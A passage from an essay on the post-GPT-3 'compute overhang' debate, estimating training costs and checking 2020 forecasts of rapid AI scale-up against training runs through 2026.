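This can support either side. Developers may have fallen far behind what they could do, in which case they could quickly return to the trend, or the trend may have reached the limit of what anyone was willing to pay. A run of a million petaflop/s-days would have cost about $1.5 billion at GPT-3's rental price, and another two years on the trend would have multiplied the compute by more than a hundred again. Gwern reported that most people expected the trend to break down soon, and agreed that such extrapolations were a good reason to think so.

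### The price of a run a thousand times larger

Cost estimates for larger runs depend heavily on the price of a petaflop/s-day. Proponents of the overhang argument used two prices that differed by a factor of 40.

The higher price was $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. Proponents assumed a V100 that costs $10,000, runs at 30 TFLOP/s and recovers its purchase price in a year. The chip delivers about 11 petaflop/s-days in that year, at just over $900 each, which they rounded up.

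The lower price was $25 per petaflop/s-day. It was based on the RTX 2080 Ti, an NVIDIA graphics card for gamers that cost about $1,000 and could in theory reach 125 TFLOP/s with its tensor cores. Running at full speed for a year, the card would deliver about 46 petaflop/s-days at roughly $22 each. Proponents argued that much of the difference between the lower and higher prices was due to the high prices NVIDIA could charge for data-centre chips, so a determined buyer might avoid paying it.

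OpenAI's measured speed gives a third price. At $1.50 an hour and 24.6 TFLOP/s, a petaflop/s-day costs about $1,460.

| Size of run | At $25 | At $1,000 | At $1,460 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (3,640 petaflop/s-days) | $91,000 | $3.6 million | $5.3 million |
| 100 times GPT-3 | $9.1 million | $364 million | $530 million |
| 275 times GPT-3 (1 million petaflop/s-days) | $25 million | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
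| 1,000 times GPT-3 | $91 million | $3.6 billion | $5.3 billion |

The lowest price, in the first row, is not credible. At $25 per petaflop/s-day, OpenAI could have trained GPT-3 for about $90,000. Proponents suspected the price was unrealistic, and offered it only as a lower bound that other bottlenecks would keep developers from reaching. It assumes 100% utilisation and leaves out servers, networking and electricity. At the 20% utilisation that OpenAI achieved, the card alone would cost about $110 per petaflop/s-day, and a thousandfold scale-up would cost $400 million before those other expenses.

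The arithmetic for the largest model also contains an error. Proponents said a model 1,000 times as large as GPT-3 would need one "ZFLOPS-day" and cost $1 billion. A ZFLOPS-day is a day at 10^21 operations per second, or 1 million petaflop/s-days. That much compute does cost $1 billion at $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, but it is only 275 times what GPT-3 used. Using 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would cost $3.6 billion at that price, and $5.3 billion at the price implied by OpenAI's measured speed.

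The error barely weakens the argument for a hundredfold increase, which a large technology firm could afford at any price in the table. It matters more for a thousandfold increase, which at realistic prices would cost 9% to 13% of one firm's yearly spending on research and capital. Few boards would approve that for a single experiment.

Buying the hardware would cost even more. A run with 100 times GPT-3's compute would occupy about 40,500 V100s for a year, and these would cost some $800 million with servers and networking. Finishing it in 15 days, as GPT-3 did on the figures above, would take a million V100s, costing about $20 billion. A run with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need about 405,000 V100s for a year, costing $8 billion. These sums assume that a developer could buy that many chips and that they would work together as efficiently as 10,000 did.

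### The price of human-level prediction

Gwern also tried to estimate how much compute a model would need to predict text as well as a person does. *The Scaling Hypothesis* starts from the curve that Brown and colleagues fitted to the GPT-3 models:

loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048

where C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3, the formula gives a loss of about 1.73. Gwern guessed that a human's loss would be about half of that, 0.86. Halving the loss on this curve takes about 2.2 million times as much compute. At GPT-3's price, the run would cost around $10 trillion, which is more than 40% of US output in 2021.

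No buyer in 2020 could have paid that. Gwern expected it to become affordable through cheaper hardware and better algorithms, which by one estimate were halving the cost of a given level of performance every 16 months. At that rate, the price would fall to roughly $1 billion after 14 halvings, in about 2038.

The weak point is the guess about humans. Gwern found no measurement of human performance on the text that the scaling curve describes, and pieced the guess together from two other tests. In one of them, the human score was itself an extrapolation. In the other, OpenAI had given a range for humans without a source. Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible, and small changes to the guess show why:

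| If GPT-3's loss is this many times a human's | Compute needed, relative to GPT-3 | Cost at $5 million per GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4,700 times | $23 billion |
| 2 | About 2 million times | About $10 trillion |
| 2.5 | 195 million times | About $1,000 trillion |

The first sum is about the price of the collider that physicists wanted, and the last is more than ten times the world's annual output. The formula also assumes that loss can keep falling towards zero, which it can't. The estimate is therefore useless as a price, but it does show that the budget comparison cannot establish that human-level AI was affordable in 2020, at least by scaling alone. Proponents' case did not depend on that, because they thought a much smaller increase might already produce a system of great economic value.

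### Affordable is not the same as worthwhile

A company with $40 billion to spend could afford any one of many billion-dollar projects, but it rejects nearly all of them. Most of the money is also already committed to salaries, existing products and data centres for paying customers.

Gwern's list has another weakness as evidence of what societies will pay for. Nearly everything on it found a sponsor, and it omits equally affordable projects that never did. The sponsors also had reasons unrelated to price. The United States, for example, built the atomic bomb because it was at war and feared that Germany would build one first.

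Some critics of GPT-3 accepted that it was affordable but disagreed with its proponents about what the money would buy. In VentureBeat, Guy Van den Broeck, a computer scientist at UCLA, compared GPT-3 to a very tall skyscraper in an oil-rich country. Such a building takes a lot of money and engineering, but nobody thinks it advances science or worries about falling behind because someone else has paid for a taller one.

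OpenAI's first price list gives an idea of how many customers a larger model would have needed. TechTalks reported in September 2020 that customers could pay $400 a month for 10 million tokens of GPT-3's output. To recover $1 billion at that rate, a developer would need about 208,000 such customers for a year, before paying anything to run the model. GPT-3 would have needed only about 1,100. A developer could charge more for a better model or attract far more users with it, but in 2020 no one could point to a market of that size.

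Proponents argued that a firm could justify spending $1 billion on a larger model even if it had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening up a $1 trillion market. The arithmetic is correct, and it explains why they found the low spending so strange, but the market size and the odds were both guesses.

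## Forecasts of a rapid scale-up and what happened

In 2020, people who agreed that GPT-3 had been cheap disagreed about what would happen next. One expected projects a hundred times larger within months. Gwern thought such projects were just as affordable but doubted that many organisations would attempt them. A more cautious group expected spending on training to grow much more slowly than it had in the 2010s. Developers first trained a model with a hundred times GPT-3's compute about four years later, and it cost far less than the 2020 estimates implied.

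### What the forecasters expected

The boldest forecast, made in July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper, was that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months. The forecaster considered it entirely plausible that a firm would immediately spend $1 billion or more on such a project, and thought existing technology budgets could support models up to 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 in the very near term.

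The obstacles he himself listed did not fit well with a timeline of "months". He thought engineers might need longer than that to test new ways of connecting hundreds of thousands of chips, and that chip-makers would struggle to raise output so quickly.

His forecast for growth beyond a thousandfold increase depended on what the model could do. If it was obviously better than people at a wide range of economic work, investors would keep paying for larger models until the spending reached a substantial share of world output. If it was not, he hoped progress would slow to the pace of hardware improvement in the 2010s.

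Gwern also thought the money to scale up was available, but expected most of the people who controlled it to leave it unspent. *The Scaling Hypothesis* predicts further scaling, by 100 to 1,000 times, without giving a date. Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", because the idea that scale alone produces intelligence was so unpopular and so hard to prove in advance.

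Other forecasters started from the trend in training costs. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a 2020 draft report on when to expect transformative AI, predicted that spending growth would probably slow greatly during the 2020s. In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, argued that developers could not afford to continue the earlier trend. Epoch AI summarised both predictions a year later and gave two reasons for them: leading developers were not willing to spend that much, and nobody could sustain such a growth rate for long.

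Epoch AI then estimated that the cost of a typical notable training run had grown by a factor of about three a year between 2009 and 2022, but that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of only about 1.6 a year since 2015. It forecast that the most expensive run of 2025 would cost $380 million, with a 90% range from $55 million to $1.5 billion, and that costs would grow by a factor of 1.6 a year after that. At that rate, a single run would cost 1% of US output around 2040. Extending the faster trend instead gave 2032.

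### A retraction after nine months

In the spring of 2021, a reader of the July 2020 forecast pointed out to its author that nobody had announced a project with close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. He agreed and wrote that reality had fallen well short of his fears. He said he now found his original post rather shrill and regretted not making more concrete predictions.

He attributed the mistake to assuming that GPT-3 had changed other people's minds about as much as his own. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety, even among people he would have expected to do so. Executives who had thought less about AI were even less likely to reorganise their budgets around one result.

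He still believed that developers could run AI projects on vastly larger budgets, but persuading the people who held those budgets had turned out to be much harder than he had thought. He added that he was not unhappy about this. His retraction concerned how firms behave, not the comparison between GPT-3's cost and their budgets.

He also made a smaller forecast, that there was a substantial chance somebody would reveal a model 10 times larger within 18 months, but that a hundredfold increase in that time was very unlikely. If the 18 months ran from the original post, they ended in January 2022, when the largest known training run had used less than three times GPT-3's compute. If they ran from the retraction, they ended in October 2022, by which time Google had announced PaLM, which used about eight times GPT-3's compute.

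On the second reading, the forecast narrowly missed. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, with more than 60 times GPT-3's compute, in August 2022 but did not announce it until March 2023, so a tenfold jump had happened before the deadline without the public knowing.

### Why a trillion parameters was not a hundredfold jump

Parameter counts made some models of the period look much larger than they were. In January 2021 Google described the Switch Transformer, which had 1.6 trillion parameters, about nine times as many as GPT-3. Anyone who measured progress by parameter counts could have concluded that the rapid scale-up had begun.

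The Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model. GPT-3 uses every parameter to process every token, so its training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with many parallel versions, called experts, and adds a small component, the router, that sends each token to only one or a few of them. For such a model, the formula should therefore count only the parameters active for a given token, which can be a small fraction of the total.

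A model with 1 trillion parameters that used only 20 billion of them on each token would take 6 × 20 billion × 300 billion operations, or 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, to train on 300 billion tokens. That is about a ninth of what GPT-3 took, although the model would have nearly six times as many parameters. Patterson and colleagues estimate that the Switch Transformer, a real model of this kind, took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train, roughly a quarter of GPT-3's total.

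The inactive parameters are still useful, because different experts can store different knowledge. By one estimate, a model that uses an eighth of its parameters on each token performs about as well as an ordinary model trained with three times the compute. For a model that uses a thirtieth, the figure is six times. These gains are valuable but far smaller than a factor of 100. These models also cost less to train than GPT-3, so they were not evidence of whether anyone would pay for a far larger run.

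### The largest runs from 2020 to 2026

Training compute gives a better record of the scale-up. In the table below, the compute figures for Megatron-Turing NLG, Gopher, PaLM and Llama 3.1 are six times the product of their published parameter and token counts. The fifth column shows what each run would have cost at GPT-3's rental price of about $1,460 per petaflop/s-day, and the last column gives an estimate of the actual cost where available.

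| Model | Announced | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Cost at GPT-3's price | Estimated actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1 | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and NVIDIA) | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.7 | $14 million | – |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.6 | $8.5 million | – |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 | $43 million | About $3 million |
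| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67 | $350 million | $40 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 120 | $640 million | About $60 million |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | Over 10^26 | Over 317 | Over $1.7 billion | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,600 | $8.4 billion | $490 million |

The actual costs were calculated in different ways. The figures for GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 are rental prices. The figure for GPT-4 is the value the hardware lost during the run plus the cost of energy, and the figure for PaLM is the lost value alone. Both methods usually give a lower figure than the rental price. The PaLM figure is Epoch AI's figure for Minerva, a version of PaLM with some further training. For Grok 4, Epoch AI calculated both a rental price and a cost based on hardware and energy, and both came to $490 million. It warned that its estimates of Grok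 4's compute and chip time depend on xAI's public statements, which were often vague.

For almost two years after GPT-3, the largest known training run grew by less than a factor of three. The big jump came between PaLM and GPT-4. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, training GPT-4 took about 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips 90 to 100 days. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, that comes to about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

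It is uncertain which model was the first to use more than 100 times GPT-3's training compute. Llama 3.1 405B is the first whose developer published enough to confirm it. Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, may have passed that level earlier, but Google gave no figure, and Epoch AI lists the model only as one known to exceed 10^25 FLOP, or 32 times GPT-3. It is also uncertain which model first passed 1,000 times GPT-3, or 3.15 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 3, which Epoch AI names as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP, may have done so, but Grok 4 is the safer candidate.

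Enthusiasm for scaling wavered even as these numbers rose. According to Transformer, headlines in late 2024 declared scaling dead because companies were no longer getting enough return from larger runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, the same month as Grok 3, was widely considered a disappointment.

Overall, the record looks like fast, fairly regular growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at five times a year since 2020. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years and a thousandfold increase a little over four. Developers could sustain this growth by raising their budgets each year, without discovering an overhang.

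### The largest run of late 2026

Leading developers now keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so there is little public information about runs after Grok 4. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and one of the researchers behind the 2020 scaling laws, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that some of these models had advanced the state of the art, and that some used considerably less compute than that. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the figures, and attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

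backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the limit covers later stages of training as well as the initial text prediction. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, to have used more. Earlier in the year, outside observers had estimated what Anthropic could have done with a few hundred megawatts of chips in three months, and guessed that Mythos took 1 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 3,200 to 4,100 times as much as GPT-3. If they were right, Mythos used more compute than Grok 4, but the evidence is indirect and McCandlish's remarks are a reason to lower such guesses.

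His figures also count against a more recent forecast by Epoch AI, which extrapolated that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. If most of a leading developer's models fell below that threshold in 2026, the true number may be much smaller.

The 2020 forecasts treated the size of the largest training run as a proxy for how advanced AI would be. But in 2026, Anthropic advanced the state of the art with models that each used less than a fifth of the training compute of a model xAI had released a year earlier.

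### Timing, size and price

A forecast can be wrong about when something happens and right about whether it does. The table separates the two, and adds price.

| Forecast | Timing | Size | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects 100 times larger within months (July 2020) | Wrong: 41 to 48 months | Right in the end, and passed | $1 billion or more was far too high for 100 times |
| A model 10 times larger within 18 months (spring 2021) | Missed by about five months, counting from the retraction | Eight times by the deadline | None given |
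| Gwern: 100 to 1,000 times, with no arms race (2020) | No date; right about the race until late 2022 | Right | Also too high |
| Cotra, and Lohn and Musser: much slower growth in spending (2020, 2022) | Right | Compute growth more than halved | Spending growth fell from about 9 times a year to 3.5 |
| Epoch AI: $380 million for the largest run of 2025 (2023) | Right | None given | Close: about $490 million |

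The bold forecast was wrong mainly about timing. Its author had named Facebook as one of the firms that would respond to GPT-3, and Facebook's parent company did train a model 120 times larger, but not until four years later.

The price forecasts were wrong in the opposite direction, because computing became much cheaper. Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 but cost only about 92 times as much. It used 246 million hours of H100 time, about 69 times GPT-3's chip-hours, and each H100 did about 23 times as much work per hour as the older V100. The H100 rented for around $2 an hour, against $1.50 for the V100. After five years of new chips, a petaflop/s-day therefore cost about $85. That was much closer to the proponents' optimistic $25 than to their cautious $1,000, even though they had offered $25 as a lower bound that nobody would reach soon.

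Gwern suggested that a hundredfold scale-up might cost up to a hundredth of the Manhattan Project, or $280 million. Training Llama 3.1 took about 31 million H100-hours, or roughly $60 million at $2 an hour.

Gwern was right about the arms race for about two years and then wrong. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) dates the investment boom to the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, after which NVIDIA's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in a year. Some of the change came earlier, and Gwern acknowledged in 2022 that Google's two AI labs had moved enormously towards scaling since GPT-3. Gwern had been closer to the truth than most in thinking that the GPT-3 paper would not be enough to persuade people with large budgets, but ChatGPT's popularity seems to have persuaded them.

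Lohn and Musser were right that the old trend could not last. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months (more than 11-fold growth a year) from AlphaGo Zero until the release of Grok 4, the largest run would have taken about 3 × 10^11 petaflop/s-days. Even at the low price per petaflop/s-day of Grok 4's training, this would have cost about $27 trillion, nearly a year's output of the United States. But even with "much slower growth", the cost of the largest runs more than tripled each year.

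Epoch AI's 2023 forecast was the most accurate on cost. Its central estimate for mid-2025 was $380 million, which was off by less than a third. Simply extrapolating from its estimate for Minerva would have given only about $100 million, but the forecasters adjusted, partly by intuition, for biases they suspected in their own data. The forecast's range was $55 million to $1.5 billion, and one good result doesn't prove the method.

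The conditional part of the July 2020 forecast is harder to score. It predicted vast investment only after a model a thousand times larger had proved clearly superior to people. The investment began before any such model existed, and much of it has gone into data centres for running AI rather than into ever larger single training runs.

### The first billion-dollar run

No training run is publicly known to have cost $1 billion, though several forecasts implied that one would by about now. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected a single run to cost close to $1 billion that year. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* calculated that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing as they had. If costs had grown 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million in July 2025, the first billion-dollar run would have come in early 2026.

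The cost of the most expensive known run has grown more slowly than that trend. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run to date in Epoch AI's database, adjusted for inflation. In July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, so it had about doubled each year since 2023. Either the growth has slowed, as Epoch AI predicted in 2023, or the most expensive runs are among those that developers no longer describe.

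Going by guesses about Claude Mythos, a billion-dollar training run may already have happened, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it. A run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $980 million at Grok 4's price per operation. Newer chips would lower that cost, and the rise in rental prices during 2026 would raise it.

Developers' total development costs, which include experiments, research into new methods and the production of training data as well as final training, passed $1 billion some time ago. Briefly's *Final training of AI models is a fraction of their total cost*, a summary of work by Epoch AI, reports that only about 10% of OpenAI's $5 billion research and development budget went on final training runs. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai reported a similar pattern.

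This affects how to score the July 2020 forecast, which was about larger "projects". GPT-3 probably cost between $9 million and $42 million, including experiments and staff, so a hundred times as much would be between $0.9 billion and $4.2 billion. OpenAI's budget was already above that range in 2024, although it covered several models. In terms of total spending on a research programme, the hundredfold increase was complete about a year before any single training run cost even half a billion dollars.

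The gap has since widened at Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most of its 2026 models took, would cost just under $100 million at Grok 4's price per FLOP, or about 1% of that quarter's spending. The rest of the spending had to cover experiments and serving customers.

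Total development cost is a better guide to who can compete than the cost of the final training run. A newcomer with $500 million could pay for Grok 4's final run, but not for the research needed to learn how to carry it out.

### How much room is left

Stein-Perlman defines a compute overhang by how much larger developers could quickly make the largest training run. An estimate for late 2026 can start from the largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At the same efficiency as the chips that trained Grok 4, it could repeat that training run in about a week.

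A training run that used the whole site for 90 days would take about 6.6 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 13 times as much as Grok 4 and about 21,000 times as much as GPT-3. It would cost roughly $6.6 billion at 2025 rental prices, and the owner would have to stop using the site for everything else. A factor of 13 is a substantial overhang, but in 2020 the proponents talked about a factor of 100 to 1,000.

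Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data center in December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4 every month. A lab can use that capacity to train one enormous model or to run many experiments. Labs seem to have mostly preferred experiments, since only a small share of their budgets goes to final training runs.

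Rising training costs also used up much of the financial room to scale that proponents had pointed to. In 2020, three technology firms spent a combined $100 billion a year on research and capital, 20,000 times GPT-3's training cost. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 2,000 times the cost of training Grok 4. The two totals cover different kinds of spending, so the comparison is loose, but the total grew tenfold while the cost of the largest known training run grew nearly a hundredfold.

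Some of the remaining room to scale is in computers that other companies use. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta owned another third, but their AI labs probably had only about half of that, because the two companies also need chips to serve cloud customers and choose what appears in people's feeds. Together, these five developers therefore probably had less than half of the total.

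That share can't grow for long. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and keep growing at those relative rates, they will have 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. To keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about 1% of world output. Epoch AI concluded that this would be possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

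The compute that the leading labs do not use is also in use elsewhere. Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) describes a shortage. Newman uses "overhang" more broadly than the 2020 proponents did. When ChatGPT appeared, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch production to AI. AI developers also had a large supply of digital text to train on, and most office work was already done on computers. These conditions let the world's AI computing capacity grow a thousandfold from the start of 2022, by Newman's figures.

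By the spring of 2026, demand for compute had overtaken supply. AI agents, which work on a task for minutes or hours at a time, can use more tokens in a day for one software engineer than a casual ChatGPT user needs in a year. AI companies tightened usage limits or began to charge by use. H100 rental prices had been falling as the chips aged, but now they began to rise. Epoch AI estimated that the price of chip time rose about 30% in the year to May. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's first Colossus data centre and part of the second.

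Production can't simply shift further towards AI, because AI already takes so much of it. Newman cites a forecast that AI would use most of the world's output of memory chips in 2026 and 69% in 2027. AI's demand for memory had already made laptops and phones more expensive. In October, Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, down from roughly 6 in 2023.

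A developer that wants a much larger run in late 2026 must therefore outbid other users for chips or take them from its own paying customers. In 2020, a run a hundred times larger would have cost about 1% of a large technology firm's annual spending on research and capital, and almost nobody was competing to do it.

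## Whether low budgets reflected disbelief or reasonable doubt about returns

After GPT-3, developers took about four years to train a model with a hundred times as much compute, although several technology firms could have paid for one in 2020. Gwern thought these firms held back because they did not believe in scaling. But a firm that took scaling seriously could also have had good reasons to wait. Nobody knew what a larger model could do, who would pay for it or how soon rivals would match it, and the price of training was falling.

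The reason budgets were low matters for the overhang argument. If firms did not believe in scaling, one striking result might have led them to spend much more all at once. If they doubted the returns, they would probably have raised spending gradually as evidence of demand came in.

### Gwern's account of Google and DeepMind

Google's inaction was the hardest to explain, because its researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, and the company had plenty of chips. *The Scaling Hypothesis* attributes Google's lack of a GPT-3 equivalent to the beliefs of its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind.

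Gwern considered Google Brain too practical and short-term for such an expensive speculation. Google Brain experimented with mixture-of-experts models, but mostly because it expected to use them in products such as Google Translate. DeepMind was aiming for artificial general intelligence and accepted that the parts of such a system would be very large, but it expected to invent them one at a time, with the mammalian brain as a guide. A lab with that plan wants compute mainly to search for the right algorithms and has little reason to use it all on one simple algorithm. DeepMind also had Google's funding and saw no need to hurry.

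OpenAI had less money and fewer staff than DeepMind, so it could not hope to beat DeepMind at its own approach. It bet instead on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that simple networks become intelligent if they are large enough and learn from enough varied data. If the bet failed, OpenAI would lose little, because it was unlikely to beat DeepMind anyway. Gwern thought competitors could copy OpenAI's work fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions". OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever had said much the same about the rise of neural networks, arguing that once researchers had the data and the compute, what they still needed was conviction.

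In an online discussion in 2020, one participant compared the technology firms to carmakers. At any time in the previous 15 years, a carmaker could have concluded that the future was electric, yet the industry was slow to switch. Gwern agreed, and added that carmakers had never seriously doubted the future of electric cars, but had kept assuming it was far enough off that a small research programme seemed sufficient.

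The carmaker analogy fits a firm that believes in scaling but sees no reason to act this year. It fits DeepMind less well because, according to Gwern, DeepMind thought scaling alone was the wrong method. The analogy also doesn't show that waiting was a mistake, since a carmaker that waited avoided years of building cars around expensive batteries.

Gwern had no inside knowledge of the labs, and judged their beliefs from what they published and what researchers wrote on Twitter. Gwern also cited the fact that by late October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, no other lab had published a conventional model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters. Disbelief would explain this, but five months is also a short time to plan, fund and finish such a project.

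In 2020 Gwern expected OpenAI's rivals to be too set in their ways to change course until it was too late. In 2022 Gwern wrote that DeepMind had turned to scaling fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly. By then, Gwern thought the bigger obstacle was organisational, because the labs seemed unable to release products and their researchers kept leaving for start-ups. DeepMind's change of direction suggests that evidence could change its earlier view.

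### Believers who could not get the chips

Some people at Google had believed in very large models all along. David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI and later helped lead Google Brain, described this in a 2024 Latent Space interview, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. He said that Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher, had been talking about trillion-parameter models since 2017. While OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, Luan woke up every day worried that Shazeer would get there first.

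After moving to Google, Luan found out why this had not happened. Google Brain distributed chips through an internal market, the Brain Credit Marketplace, where researchers bought them with credits at prices set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted a giant run had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. Luan thought Google would have crushed OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half of its AI chips.

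An internal market like this makes sense if good ideas are scarce and nobody knows which will succeed, but it works badly if the best use of the chips is one enormous run. Google could therefore have failed to build GPT-3 first without anyone there deciding that scaling would fail. Luan worked at both companies, but he was speaking four years later, and he credits OpenAI's success to the focused style of management that he had promoted there.

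Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes Google's co-founder as saying that the company "messed up" by underinvesting after it published the transformer paper, and that it did not necessarily invest in scaling up compute. He also said that Google was too scared to release chatbots because they "say dumb things". His admission supports Gwern's view, though he made it after OpenAI's success had made Google's caution look like a mistake. The fear of embarrassing chatbots was also a doubt about selling the product, and a firm could have that doubt while fully believing in scaling.

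Conviction explains why OpenAI built GPT-3 and Google did not, but it does not explain as well why the next hundredfold increase in compute took four years. OpenAI had the conviction, and Latent Space reports that a 2019 demonstration of GPT-2 helped it win $1 billion from Microsoft. Yet it did not finish training GPT-4 until August 2022. Money may have been one reason, since a run with a hundred times GPT-3's compute, at the same rental price, would have cost more than half of Microsoft's investment. Gwern thought in 2021 that OpenAI had become complacent while it turned into a software business.

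### What a lower loss would buy

Believers in scaling did not know what they would get for their money either. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern calculated that a thousandfold increase in compute would lower GPT-3's loss from about 1.73 to 1.24. Gwern wrote "I don't know" about what abilities this improvement would bring, and added that nobody else seemed to know.

Gwern had long doubted that text prediction would lead to intelligence. A model that predicted text perfectly would have to understand it, but learning to predict that well might take more text than exists, or the model might spend its capacity on memorising facts. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind, but other people remained doubtful and had some good arguments.

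The most careful of these arguments came from a pseudonymous blogger, nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*. nost accepted that loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities, but disagreed about how quickly models would improve with scale. A firm's spare billions matter if ten times the compute makes a model noticeably smarter, but not if that takes 10^100 times the compute.

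Enthusiasts expected fast progress because GPT-3 seemed much smarter than GPT-2. nost argued that the evidence for this was poor, because a prompt tests both whether the model can do a task and whether it can guess which task the user wants, and larger models get better at both. For example, GPT-3 translated French better after seeing sample translations, but it could not have learned French from a hundred sentences. Another researcher found that when GPT-3 failed without samples, it had often not attempted a translation at all.

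nost also compared GPT-3 with BERT-Large, an older language model about 500 times smaller. After fine-tuning, BERT-Large did about as well as GPT-3 on most of the tasks in the GPT-3 paper. Fine-tuning gives a model a direct signal about what the user wants, and GPT-3 had only prompts, so the comparison was unfair to GPT-3. nost concluded that either GPT-3 was far more capable than its scores suggested or its extra size had added little, and that more prompting could not settle which.

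Nost was also less impressed than others by the finding that people could barely tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones. Nost thought that most of the articles read like ordinary news, but that now and then one collapsed into nonsense. In nost's view, a larger model would write for longer before failing, but its failures would be just as bad.

nost wrote this as a draft in July 2021, and no longer endorsed all of it when publishing it that November. The added notes mention a method of tuning prompts that made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. They also mention early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of difficult tasks, in which some abilities appeared suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. These results count against nost's claim that scaling mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. The forecast that larger models would not be "smart" in any way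 that GPT-2 was not has aged badly. But the criticism of the 2020 evidence was sound, and a manager deciding on a budget that year had only those tests to go on.

### Rivals and customers

A much better model could still have been a poor investment. The bold July 2020 forecast listed commoditisation among the possible obstacles. If many companies train similar models, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running them, and nobody recovers the cost of training. Drug companies also spend heavily before they can sell anything, but a patent stops others from selling the same drug. Trained models have no comparable protection, so a competitor can collect similar text and train its own.

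The forecaster doubted that commoditisation would matter soon, because he thought there was so much human work to automate that many companies could profit at once. He expected it to become more important later.

Competitors caught up with GPT-3 within about two years. By May 2022, according to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, several organisations had built their own versions and Facebook was releasing one to the public. If a billion-dollar model had been copied as quickly, its owner would have had about two years to earn the money back before customers could get something similar for free. A model that expensive would probably have taken longer to copy, but nobody in 2020 could say how much longer.

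It was also unclear who the customers would be. In the 2020 discussion, one participant could not think what Google would use GPT-3 for. It was probably much more expensive to run than the system that suggests text in Gmail, and its greater accuracy might add little. Google could have sold access through its cloud business, but the market might have been too small to justify the effort. Gwern replied that better representations of text for search and advertising would be worth billions at Google's scale. Another participant pointed out that Google Search already used BERT. The value of a larger model to Google therefore depended on how much it would improve on BERT, and nobody in the discussion could measure that.

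### The value of waiting

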